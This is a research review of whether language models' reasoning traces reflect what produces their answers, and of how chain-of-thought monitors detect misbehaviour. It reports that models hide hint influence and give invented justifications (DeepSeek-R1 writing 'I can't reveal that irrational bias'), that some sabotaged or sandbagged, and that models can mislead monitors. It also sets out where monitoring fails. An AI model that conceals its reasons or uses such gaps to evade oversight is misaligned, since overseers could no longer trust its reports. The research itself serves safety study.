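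Ordinary shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. For the small model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time. The separate results look quite different from that average:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
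| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Shifts and errors could go together only because hard problems produce both, and this badly affects the pooled comparison. About 83% of the small model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. On crosswords, traces with shifts were right more often than those without.

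The researchers therefore also compared traces of the same problem. In mathematics, this reduced the small model's gap from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3, so more than half of the original gap came from which problems tend to produce shifts. On crosswords, the advantage of shifted traces fell from 10.5 points to 3.3 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The remaining 8.3 points still don't show that shifts do harm, because two traces of the same problem can differ before either contains a shift. In one, the model may make an algebra mistake in the second line, run into a contradiction and only then write "wait". That trace was already likely to reach a wrong answer before the shift. A fairer test would restart the model many times from just before the "wait" and compare the continuations that reconsider with those that carry on, as in the resampling experiments.

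The mathematics prompt also limited responses to 750 tokens, which left a model that started again at token 600 little room to finish. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave DeepSeek-R1 the same kind of prompt, it solved only about half of the problems in MATH-500, a benchmark on which a later version scores 98% with traces several times as long. The shift rate for DeepSeek-R1 is also uncertain, because the main text puts it at no more than 0.25% in mathematics and the tables at about 5%. The study is good evidence that changes of approach in short traces are uncommon and rarely correct a wrong answer, but it is much weaker evidence about long traces.

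### Rechecks after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 long traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used gpt-oss-120b to find every line that stated a possible final answer, and human annotators accepted 94% of a sample of 426 of these findings. Kang and colleagues call the text between one stated answer and the next a reflection.

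More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before. In most cases, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. These figures can make reflection look less useful than it is, because they count reflections rather than problems, and a trace can contain many reflections on an answer that was already right.

On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated an average of 6.34 answers per trace, so its 500 traces contained about 2,670 reflections after the first answer. Its accuracy rose from 95.2% for first answers to 98.4% for final answers, a net gain of 16 problems. That is about one problem per 170 reflections, but it cut the number of errors by two-thirds. On another benchmark, the same model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 95.8%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, each model's final answers were about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than its first ones.

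Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as the model stated an answer. This cut token use by 30% but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the reflections after the first stated answer did contribute to accuracy.

Reflections may help more as training material. Kang and colleagues made six versions of a set of correct traces, cutting them after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained other models on each version, using the same total number of training tokens. Models trained on the longest version were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. They suggest that longer traces expose a model to more ways of solving a problem. Traces in which a reflection corrected a mistake were no better for training than traces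 in which every reflection confirmed a right answer.

These counts exclude anything that happens before the first stated answer. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote 77% of its tokens before that point. If it tried three approaches, abandoned two and then stated an answer that it never changed, the study would record no corrections.

### Steps that barely move the answer

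*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) seems to show that much of a trace has no effect even inside the model. The researchers used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer from the internal activations of nine models as they worked through seven benchmarks. The logit lens treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last and converts its activations into probabilities for the next token.

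They then selected steps where the activations and the text gave conflicting evidence about whether the model had reached the correct answer, and where the answer's probability changed by less than .02. They call these confabulated steps. One analysis found 1,704 of them in 314 traces. The model never changed its committed answer during these steps, and in 90.1% of them the answer's probability moved by less than .001. Li and colleagues conclude that the steps were empty continuation, because real checking would sometimes have led to a revision.

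The selection of steps nearly guarantees this result. If a check exposes a mistake and the probability drops from .85 to .20, the step has moved the probability by .65, far above the limit of .02, so it cannot be among the 1,704. A step that corrects a wrong answer would usually be missing too, because it raises the probability of the right one. The 90.1% figure had some room to vary, since a selected step could have moved the probability by up to .02, but it shows only that steps chosen for having little effect on the probability usually had very little.

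Most of these steps also come before the trace states the correct answer, so many are not second thoughts. In one example, a model had to find the fastest of five students. The correct answer had a probability of .97 from the first step, and the model then calculated the speeds correctly over ten more steps. Kang and colleagues would have counted those steps as leading up to the first answer, not as reflection.

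Li and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which they replaced a confabulated step with text from another trace and had the model answer again. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which was indistinguishable from no change, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. This supports the idea that the model made little use of the confabulated steps. The difference is small, though, because most individual steps could be removed without much loss while the rest of the trace remained. The result also varied by task, and on one set of logic problems, replacing confabulated steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

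### Backtracking as a sign of a changed belief

These findings appear to contradict *Reasoning Theater*, which found that moments of backtracking or sudden realisation were about twice as common in traces where a probe's confidence in the answer had dipped. Part of the explanation is that Kang and colleagues looked only at text after a stated answer, when most of the reasoning is done. *Reasoning Theater* covered whole traces, including the stretch where a model is still weighing options or holds an intermediate guess that it later abandons.

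The studies also ask different questions about the same words. One can ask how often a change of belief comes with backtracking, or how often backtracking comes with a change of belief. The answers can be far apart when changes are rare. Here are invented figures for 1,000 steps:

| | Backtracking phrase | No such phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's leading answer changes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
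| The leading answer stays the same | 88 | 892 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In this example, 60% of the changes occur at a step with a backtracking phrase (12 of 20), but only 12% of the phrases occur at a step with a change (12 of 100). A change is still about 13 times as likely at a step with the phrase as at a step without it. A researcher could truthfully report either that backtracking marks real changes of belief or that most backtracking changes nothing.

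The published figures for DeepSeek-R1 compare whole traces, so they are consistent with this account but don't give either percentage. Even the model's most confident traces contained some backtracking, so backtracking words alone are weak evidence that anything has changed. They are probably better evidence early in a hard problem than after the model has stated the same answer three times.

### What a confirming check is worth

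A check that leaves the answer alone can still be useful if it would have caught a mistake. Let a be the chance that an answer is right before the check, and d the chance that the check catches a wrong one. If the check never rejects a right answer, the chance that an answer is right once it has passed is:

P(right | passed) = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − d))

The share of answers left unchanged barely distinguishes a good check from a useless one. Suppose 95% of answers are right before checking. A check that catches 80% of the errors still leaves 96% of answers unchanged, and 99% of those are right. If the check catches no errors, all the answers stay unchanged and 95% are right.

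To test whether an added check helps, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the small model again after it had answered, using a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right ones becoming wrong. The gain was largest for the fifth of traces in which the model had been least certain about its next tokens. But the same request lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy by 4.2 points. A second attempt also gives a model more space to work through the problem, so the request to reconsider may explain only part of the gain.

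Li and colleagues added a similar request to verify each step and tested it on 40 questions per benchmark. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 40% on graduate-level science questions. Guessing among four options would have given about 25%, so the first attempts had probably failed to produce usable answers, and the second pass may have helped mostly by finishing them. On logic problems, the request lowered the model's accuracy from 87.5% to 65%.

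A more direct test is to introduce errors before a self-check and see whether the check leads the model back to the right answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place. In one example trace, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer. In another, it did not follow the check and answered wrongly.

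They turned this idea into a score for every step. They slightly alter the numbers in the step, force an answer immediately afterwards and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

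Adding a mistake to the earlier working in a trace helps show whether the model relies on its later checks. When the earlier working is intact, the model can take its answer from there, so a check may seem to have no effect even if the model would rely on it after a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores .005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of steps were decorative for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% for the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. The scores do identify text that models can largely do without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B, another large model, preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

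However, a step with a low score can still affect the answer. Because the model must answer immediately, a second thought that helps only later, such as the switch to decimal in the base-16 problem, can score low.

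## Traces that leave out or misstate what produced the answer

An answer can depend on a trace that misstates or leaves out some of what produced that answer. To check a trace for this, researchers need to know part of the true cause, so they introduce a cause themselves.

### Planting a hint

Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, as in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study. A classifier, often another language model, then labels whether the trace in each of these cases mentions the hint.

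Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they biased models by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority, and the biases changed answers without appearing in the reasoning. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that the question therefore can't have affected the answer only through the trace, because similar traces should then have led to similar answers. Turpin and colleagues' traces were alike in never mentioning the bias, yet the answers differed. But the traces were not identical. A trace can argue for the option the bias favors without mentioning the bias, in which case the bias may have reached the answer through the trace.

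In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to limited space.

Young's own experiment tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified 69.7% of the traces from those cases as acknowledging the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition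 of acknowledgment.

A second method of classifying the same traces shows that the definition matters a great deal. The method searched for phrases such as "professor said" and used a panel of three other models only when it found none.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation, you answered…" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
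| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly every trace in the second row mentioned the professor, but the judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the opinion and then gives other grounds for the same option may not be counted as relying on it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three classifiers on these cases. On the professor hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

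Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model that is unsure may change its answer whenever the prompt changes. If that happened in 3% of the roughly 6,000 runs for each kind of hint, it would produce about 180 switches, which is more than a quarter of the top row but only 6% of the bottom row. It would be false for a trace to say that a hint changed the answer in these cases, so the very low rate for invented earlier answers may be partly an artefact. Asking each question several times without a hint would show how often the answer changes anyway.

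A model can also mention a hint in its trace without telling the user about it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords in the traces and final replies of 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the reply in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. The list included common words such as "source" and "consistent", so some matches in long traces are probably accidental. The prompt also asked the models only to select an option, so a short reply may omit the hint because it gives no reasons at all.

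### Hints that take some working out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that these hints were too simple, because a model can take in "the answer is A" within one forward pass without writing about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints that hid the answer in, for example, a brainteaser or a sum. It paired them with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts without help. The answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, so a right answer meant that the model had used the hint.

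METR examined 21,272 traces with hints that the models could not decode without writing out the steps. Only three plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed these steps. A trace passed if it did either, which is a looser standard than the usual one. In METR's illustration, the hint is "7 + 8 * 2", and the trace attributes the multiplication to a dream before correctly arriving at 23. It passes because it includes the calculation, even though the source it gives is false. When METR required traces to mention the hint, the models did not do so reliably, even with difficult hints. METR's prompt, which was unusual and written to make the models use the hints, may also have encouraged them to mention the hints.

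In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on questions that each model could answer at least half the time. They measured how often a model chose the option a hint pointed to without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For a hint that required calculation, no model exceeded 5 points. The models seldom followed such hints, and when they did, they did the calculation in the trace.

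The need to write explains only part of this. Several models could decode some of the harder hints without writing. Yet for every combination of model and hint that Dhoot and Hao tried, at least 70% of the answers that followed a hint came with a mention of it. The models often wrote out steps they could have skipped.

### A reason inserted into the trace

A hint in the question can affect the answer without going through the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* instead puts the hint inside the trace and examines how the model explains its answer to the user.

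The researchers wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers inserted a first-person sentence telling the model to leave that item out, with either a plausible reason (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name) or an extreme one (Einstein is human, and "I hate human"). For each request, three models each wrote 100 lists without the inserted sentence, 100 with the plausible reason and 100 with the extreme one, for a total of 45,000 lists. The researchers then asked why the item was missing and counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

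| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, plausible reason | Item listed, extreme reason | Disclosed, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The item's frequency fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, so the lists depended heavily on the trace. Models usually recovered when researchers altered a step in an easy mathematics problem, but a request for the greatest scientists has no correct answer to recover. The inserted sentence was also a direct instruction, and a model would hardly ever write the extreme version unprompted. The drop therefore shows how much a sentence in the trace can affect the answer, but it doesn't measure the usual effect of sentences the models write themselves.

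Most replies gave some other reason. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, explained that Einstein's foundational work came very early in the century.

The disclosure rates for plausible reasons are somewhat uncertain. In one place, the paper describes asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, and in another, asking it after all 30,000 lists with a hint. If the second description is right, many of DeepSeek-R1's replies had no omission to explain, and its disclosure rate among lists that did omit the item could be as high as 63% instead of 35.3%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%, so the finding that models rarely disclose those reasons still holds.

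The models' instructions may also have encouraged them to hide the inserted reason. In the paper's sample conversations, a system prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that its trace was private and that the user could not see it without permission. In one conversation, the model recalled the inserted reason in its trace after the follow-up question and wrote, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." It then gave the user an academic justification. Anyone who could read that trace would have learned the reason. In another conversation, the new trace recast the omission as an intentional provocation and did not admit to hiding anything, so a reader might have missed it.

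DeepSeek-R1 did report the cause when the researchers put a similar instruction about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message. It replied that it had left Lincoln out because the user had told it to.

The paper also links the invented explanations to patterns in Qwen3-8B's activations associated with sycophancy. The highest correlation among many items was 0.56, which doesn't show how strong the link is for a typical explanation.

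### Whether an unmentioned hint makes a trace idle

Many researchers treat traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an early version of Barez and colleagues' paper, estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way of interpreting the model. Much of the case against doing so rests on hint experiments. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that a trace may omit a hint because it is incomplete and still have helped produce the answer.

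In the reply, the researchers first reproduced the usual result. With three small non-reasoning models, at least 80% of the traces in which the model switched its answer did not mention the hint. They then ran further tests, mostly on the same traces.

In one test, researchers replaced the trace with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Those answers depended on traces that never mentioned the hint. Most of the others stayed the same without the trace.

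In another test, researchers trained the model to forget a single step of its trace and then asked the question again with no trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. This is weaker support for the reply because the model answered without writing a trace. The test shows that the model relied on the knowledge expressed in the step, but not that writing the step made a difference. It also favours long traces, because a trace needs only one such step to pass.

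The researchers also sampled up to 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of traces that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, the chance for Gemma-3-4B rose to nearly 90% at k = 16. The reply takes this increase as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint every time and that single traces often omit it.

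The growth does not support that conclusion. If a model mentions the hint at random in 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. For other hints, the score stayed nearly flat in the small models. The researchers consider this hard to explain by chance, but random mentions would produce the same result if they were extremely rare. A user also normally sees one trace rather than the best of 16.

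The reply's best evidence comes from swapping traces. The researchers had each model write one trace for the plain question and one for the question with the hint, then combined them in different ways. With p for the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, plain trace) − p(plain question, plain trace)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted trace) − p(plain question, plain trace)

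Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of .10 when both the question and the trace are plain. Adding only the hint to the question raises it from .10 to .35, and using only the hinted trace raises it from .10 to .40. The direct effect is .25 and the indirect effect is .30, so the trace passes on much of the hint's influence even if it never mentions the hint.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect, which passes through the trace, was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and was often about as large as the direct effect. An answer key in the metadata influenced answers mostly directly, while black squares beside the suggested answers did so mostly through the trace. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, traces written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

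A positive indirect effect does not show which part of the trace influenced the model's answer, since the model may have just copied an answer stated at the end. Removing that stated answer before the swap would show whether the argument also had an influence.

The reply's classifier was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers therefore repeated the dots test and the forgetting test on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

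The reply is right that a trace can omit a hint and still affect the answer. But a trace that passes on a hint's influence without mentioning it is like the manager's slanted list of pros and cons in the opening table. The list is persuasive, but a reader who relies on it will be wrong about why the candidate got the job.

### Right answers after invalid working

A trace can also misstate the working itself. This is hard to check at scale in ordinary language, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated word problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. For these problems, a program can identify exactly which quantities each step needs. A problem might ask how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about its manatees and some irrelevant facts about walruses. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

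They trained small models (124 million parameters) on problems of up to 15 operations with error-free step-by-step solutions, then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

A reader would have to go back to the problem to find any fault in just over half of the 750 invalid traces in the bottom row. These traces defined every symbol and had no arithmetic errors, but nearly all of them used the wrong quantity in a step.

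These traces could still have produced the answers, because their mistakes often did not affect the result. In 234 of the 377 traces with a wrong quantity, the substitution did not change the value, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. One trace added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of its organs, but both numbers were 0. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero always gives zero. A trace's validity also helped predict whether its answer was right. On the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces ended in a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

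Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems. Asked how many bones a shark has, one model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the right answer, 11. These models answered 82% of problems in the familiar range correctly but never wrote a valid trace. That average covers mostly short problems, and accuracy fell to 20% at 15 operations. A model trained to answer without a trace scored higher, at 87.6%. The swapped traces therefore seem to have contributed nothing, and the models solved the short problems without relying on them.

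Shuffling is a better example of useful text that no reader could follow. The researchers scrambled the words and symbols in the first 30% of sentences in each training trace and left the rest intact. A model trained on these traces learned to write a jumbled block followed by orderly steps. None of its traces passed the check, but it solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. The orderly steps probably account for much of the improvement, though they still had to build on quantities from the jumbled block.

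Puduppully and colleagues draw narrow conclusions. They did not measure whether the traces caused the answers, and a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally. They also warn against extrapolating from small models and artificial problems to the most capable systems. Accuracy on the longest problems differed by about ten points between two training runs that used the same method, although the share of correct answers that had valid traces was steady.

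### Causes that a writer cannot name

A reasoning trace can help produce an answer without accurately describing how it did so, and the same may be true of a person's draft. Someone might start a report intending to recommend a merger and finish it opposed, yet be unable to say which sentence changed their mind. They might point to the argument that looks strongest in the final version, although they wrote it after they had already turned against the merger. They would be wrong about which part of the drafting mattered, but the drafting could still have changed their mind.

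## What a monitor can infer from a trace

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the model's action, substitute a safer one or ask a person to review the case. Some traces are easy to judge. Korbak and colleagues give examples of misbehaving models that wrote "Let's sabotage" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Usually the evidence is less explicit, and what a monitor can infer depends on whether the model needed the trace to produce the behaviour and whether the trace includes what caused it.

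### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces might reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity. If a harmful plan takes more steps than a model can complete in a single pass, the model has to do some of the planning in the text. The second is propensity, the tendency of models to write out reasoning even when they don't need to. Both help a monitor, but training could weaken the propensity, for example by penalising long traces.

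When a model needs its trace to complete a task, some of its reasoning must go through the trace, but the harmful part may still be missing. People can read the traces of current models, which learned to write from human text, but this may not be true of other models.

When a model can do a task without a reasoning trace, a trace that shows no harmful reasoning is weak evidence of safety, because the model could have done that reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need much reasoning. Sabotaging a research project for months without detection probably does, but a model with access to a company's servers could delete a database with one command.

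### Needed traces that omit a cause

A model may need a trace for its task but not for the part of the task that the monitor is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give the example of a medical diagnosis. The model may have to write out the conversion of laboratory results into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. They distinguish four levels of necessity:

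- Level 0: the model may be able to reach the answer without a trace.
- Level 1: the model needs the trace to reach the answer.
- Level 2: the factor of interest cannot affect the answer separately from the trace. It might slightly bias many of the written steps, for example.
- Level 3: the model has to spend a number of consecutive passes mainly on that factor.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B chose between ten thyroid conditions using 22 details about each patient. The researchers removed one detail at a time and sampled many new traces. To reach level 1, they kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. They then calculated the smallest share of right diagnoses that the detail must have influenced:

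R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the chance of a correct diagnosis when the prompt includes the detail, and p₀ is the chance when it doesn't. If p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%, the detail influenced at least 20% of the correct diagnoses, so at least 20% of the traces behind them should use it. If only 1% do, that is a twentieth of the minimum.

R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field labelled "query on thyroxine", but the reasoning in the traces almost never used either. Bürger and colleagues also kept the earlier trace fixed and added the detail only at the point where the answer had settled. This produced just 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. The details therefore influenced the diagnosis mostly through the trace, which puts these failures at level 2.

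The method shows that a detail influenced some diagnoses, but it doesn't identify which ones. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and a patient's sex is a harmless stand-in for a motive to misbehave. Still, these traces were not post-hoc, and a monitor reading them would have missed a real cause. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable at level 3 if the factor needs enough consecutive passes. An earlier experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues, which probably reached that level, found nearly perfect monitorability.

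### How researchers score monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It introduces 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention tests change the model's situation, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
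- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of two theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the route the model took.
- Outcome-property tests measure something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

A monitor does not need a complete trace to follow a model's reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing long multiplication. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the working. Monitoring fails when the trace lacks information that the monitor cannot supply, or when the monitor cannot understand what the trace contains.

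The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it passes cases that don't. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and passes 90% of innocent traces scores .80 × .90 = .72. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags half of all traces at random scores .25.

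The score alone does not show how likely a flag is to be right, because that also depends on how common misbehaviour is. Suppose the same monitor reads 1,000 traces, and the model misbehaved in ten of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No misbehaviour | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only about 7% of the flags are correct. A trace that the monitor passes has a 0.2% chance of involving misbehaviour, compared with 1% before monitoring. A monitor with the two rates reversed would also score .72, but would catch nine of the ten cases and raise 198 false alarms. That monitor might be the better choice if the developer can handle a flag with little effort, for instance by having the model try again.

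In intervention tests, noise can also look like an effect. In one of OpenAI's training runs, the monitor's score on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, appeared to fall. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so there was little for the monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this method, too few valid cases remained late in the run to report a score.

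Other developers have started using the tests that OpenAI released. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that a model called Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests.

### Trace length, model size and access to actions

In OpenAI's 2025 results, models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer traces. Monitors that read traces did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They also improved faster when allowed more reasoning of their own. Monitorability was very low, and among the weakest results, in a test of whether a model's moral judgements had shifted to please the user.

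Factors other than a trace's length also affect how easy a model is to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding Gemma model, even though it wrote shorter traces on every OpenAI test the researchers ran.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100. A smaller model that reasoned more was easier to monitor than an about equally capable large model that reasoned little. Using the smaller model requires extra computation and perhaps sacrifices a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each size only once, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

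A developer can also get more text by asking the model a follow-up question about its finished answer, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Such questions improved monitoring, especially when the original trace was short. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new trace that led to it.

### Reinforcement learning

In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for the same pattern in two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They rewarded the models only for correct answers and proper formatting, and varied the training data. The table shows changes in g-mean², averaged over both models:

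| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | .17 | .03 |
| All four kinds | .15 | .09 |
| All except instruction following | .12 | .05 |
| Code | .11 | .04 |
| Mathematics | .11 | −.04 |
| Science | .06 | .00 |

The early figures come from the best point in the first 300 steps, so random fluctuations inflate them and make them harder to exceed later. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training on instructions with explicit constraints helped most at first, and also helped when researchers added it after other training. Monitorability did not reliably rise with ability, and in some areas it fell as the models improved.

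Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains in monitorability did not come mainly from answers depending more on the trace. They base this partly on attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token. As monitorability rose, the models tended to attend more to the question and less to the trace when answering. But attention weights do not establish what caused an answer, and most of the tests put a hint in the question, so attending to the question could raise the score directly. They also changed the conclusion at the end of traces and checked whether the answer followed. For the larger model, versions whose answers followed the change more often also tended to have high monitorability, which suggests that dependence on the trace may have played a part.

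Harder questions produced lower scores, which seems to contradict the argument from necessity. However, a hint can give a model the answer to a question it could not solve, so the model does not need a trace to choose that answer. A trace's usefulness for monitoring depends on how much reasoning the monitored behaviour takes, which may be very little even on a hard question.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on the evaluation suite, using monitors with access to different information:

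| What the monitor could read, besides the task | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| The trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| The trace, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly so. On three tests, the gap largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. This fits with Astra's much greater ability to reason without writing. But a monitor still has to work with the traces Astra writes, including the short and empty ones.

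In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its traces were long. One test involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. Across many runs, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that appeared independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this test the answers could give a monitor information that the traces did not.

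The higher scores for monitors that read only actions are partly misleading. On one test, Astra's violations were simply more conspicuous. On two others, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A monitor that reads only actions also can't settle some questions, such as whether a poor result was deliberate.

The UK's AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, and that it contained more unclear phrases. A model could also deliberately mislead a monitor, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at doing this when instructed to.

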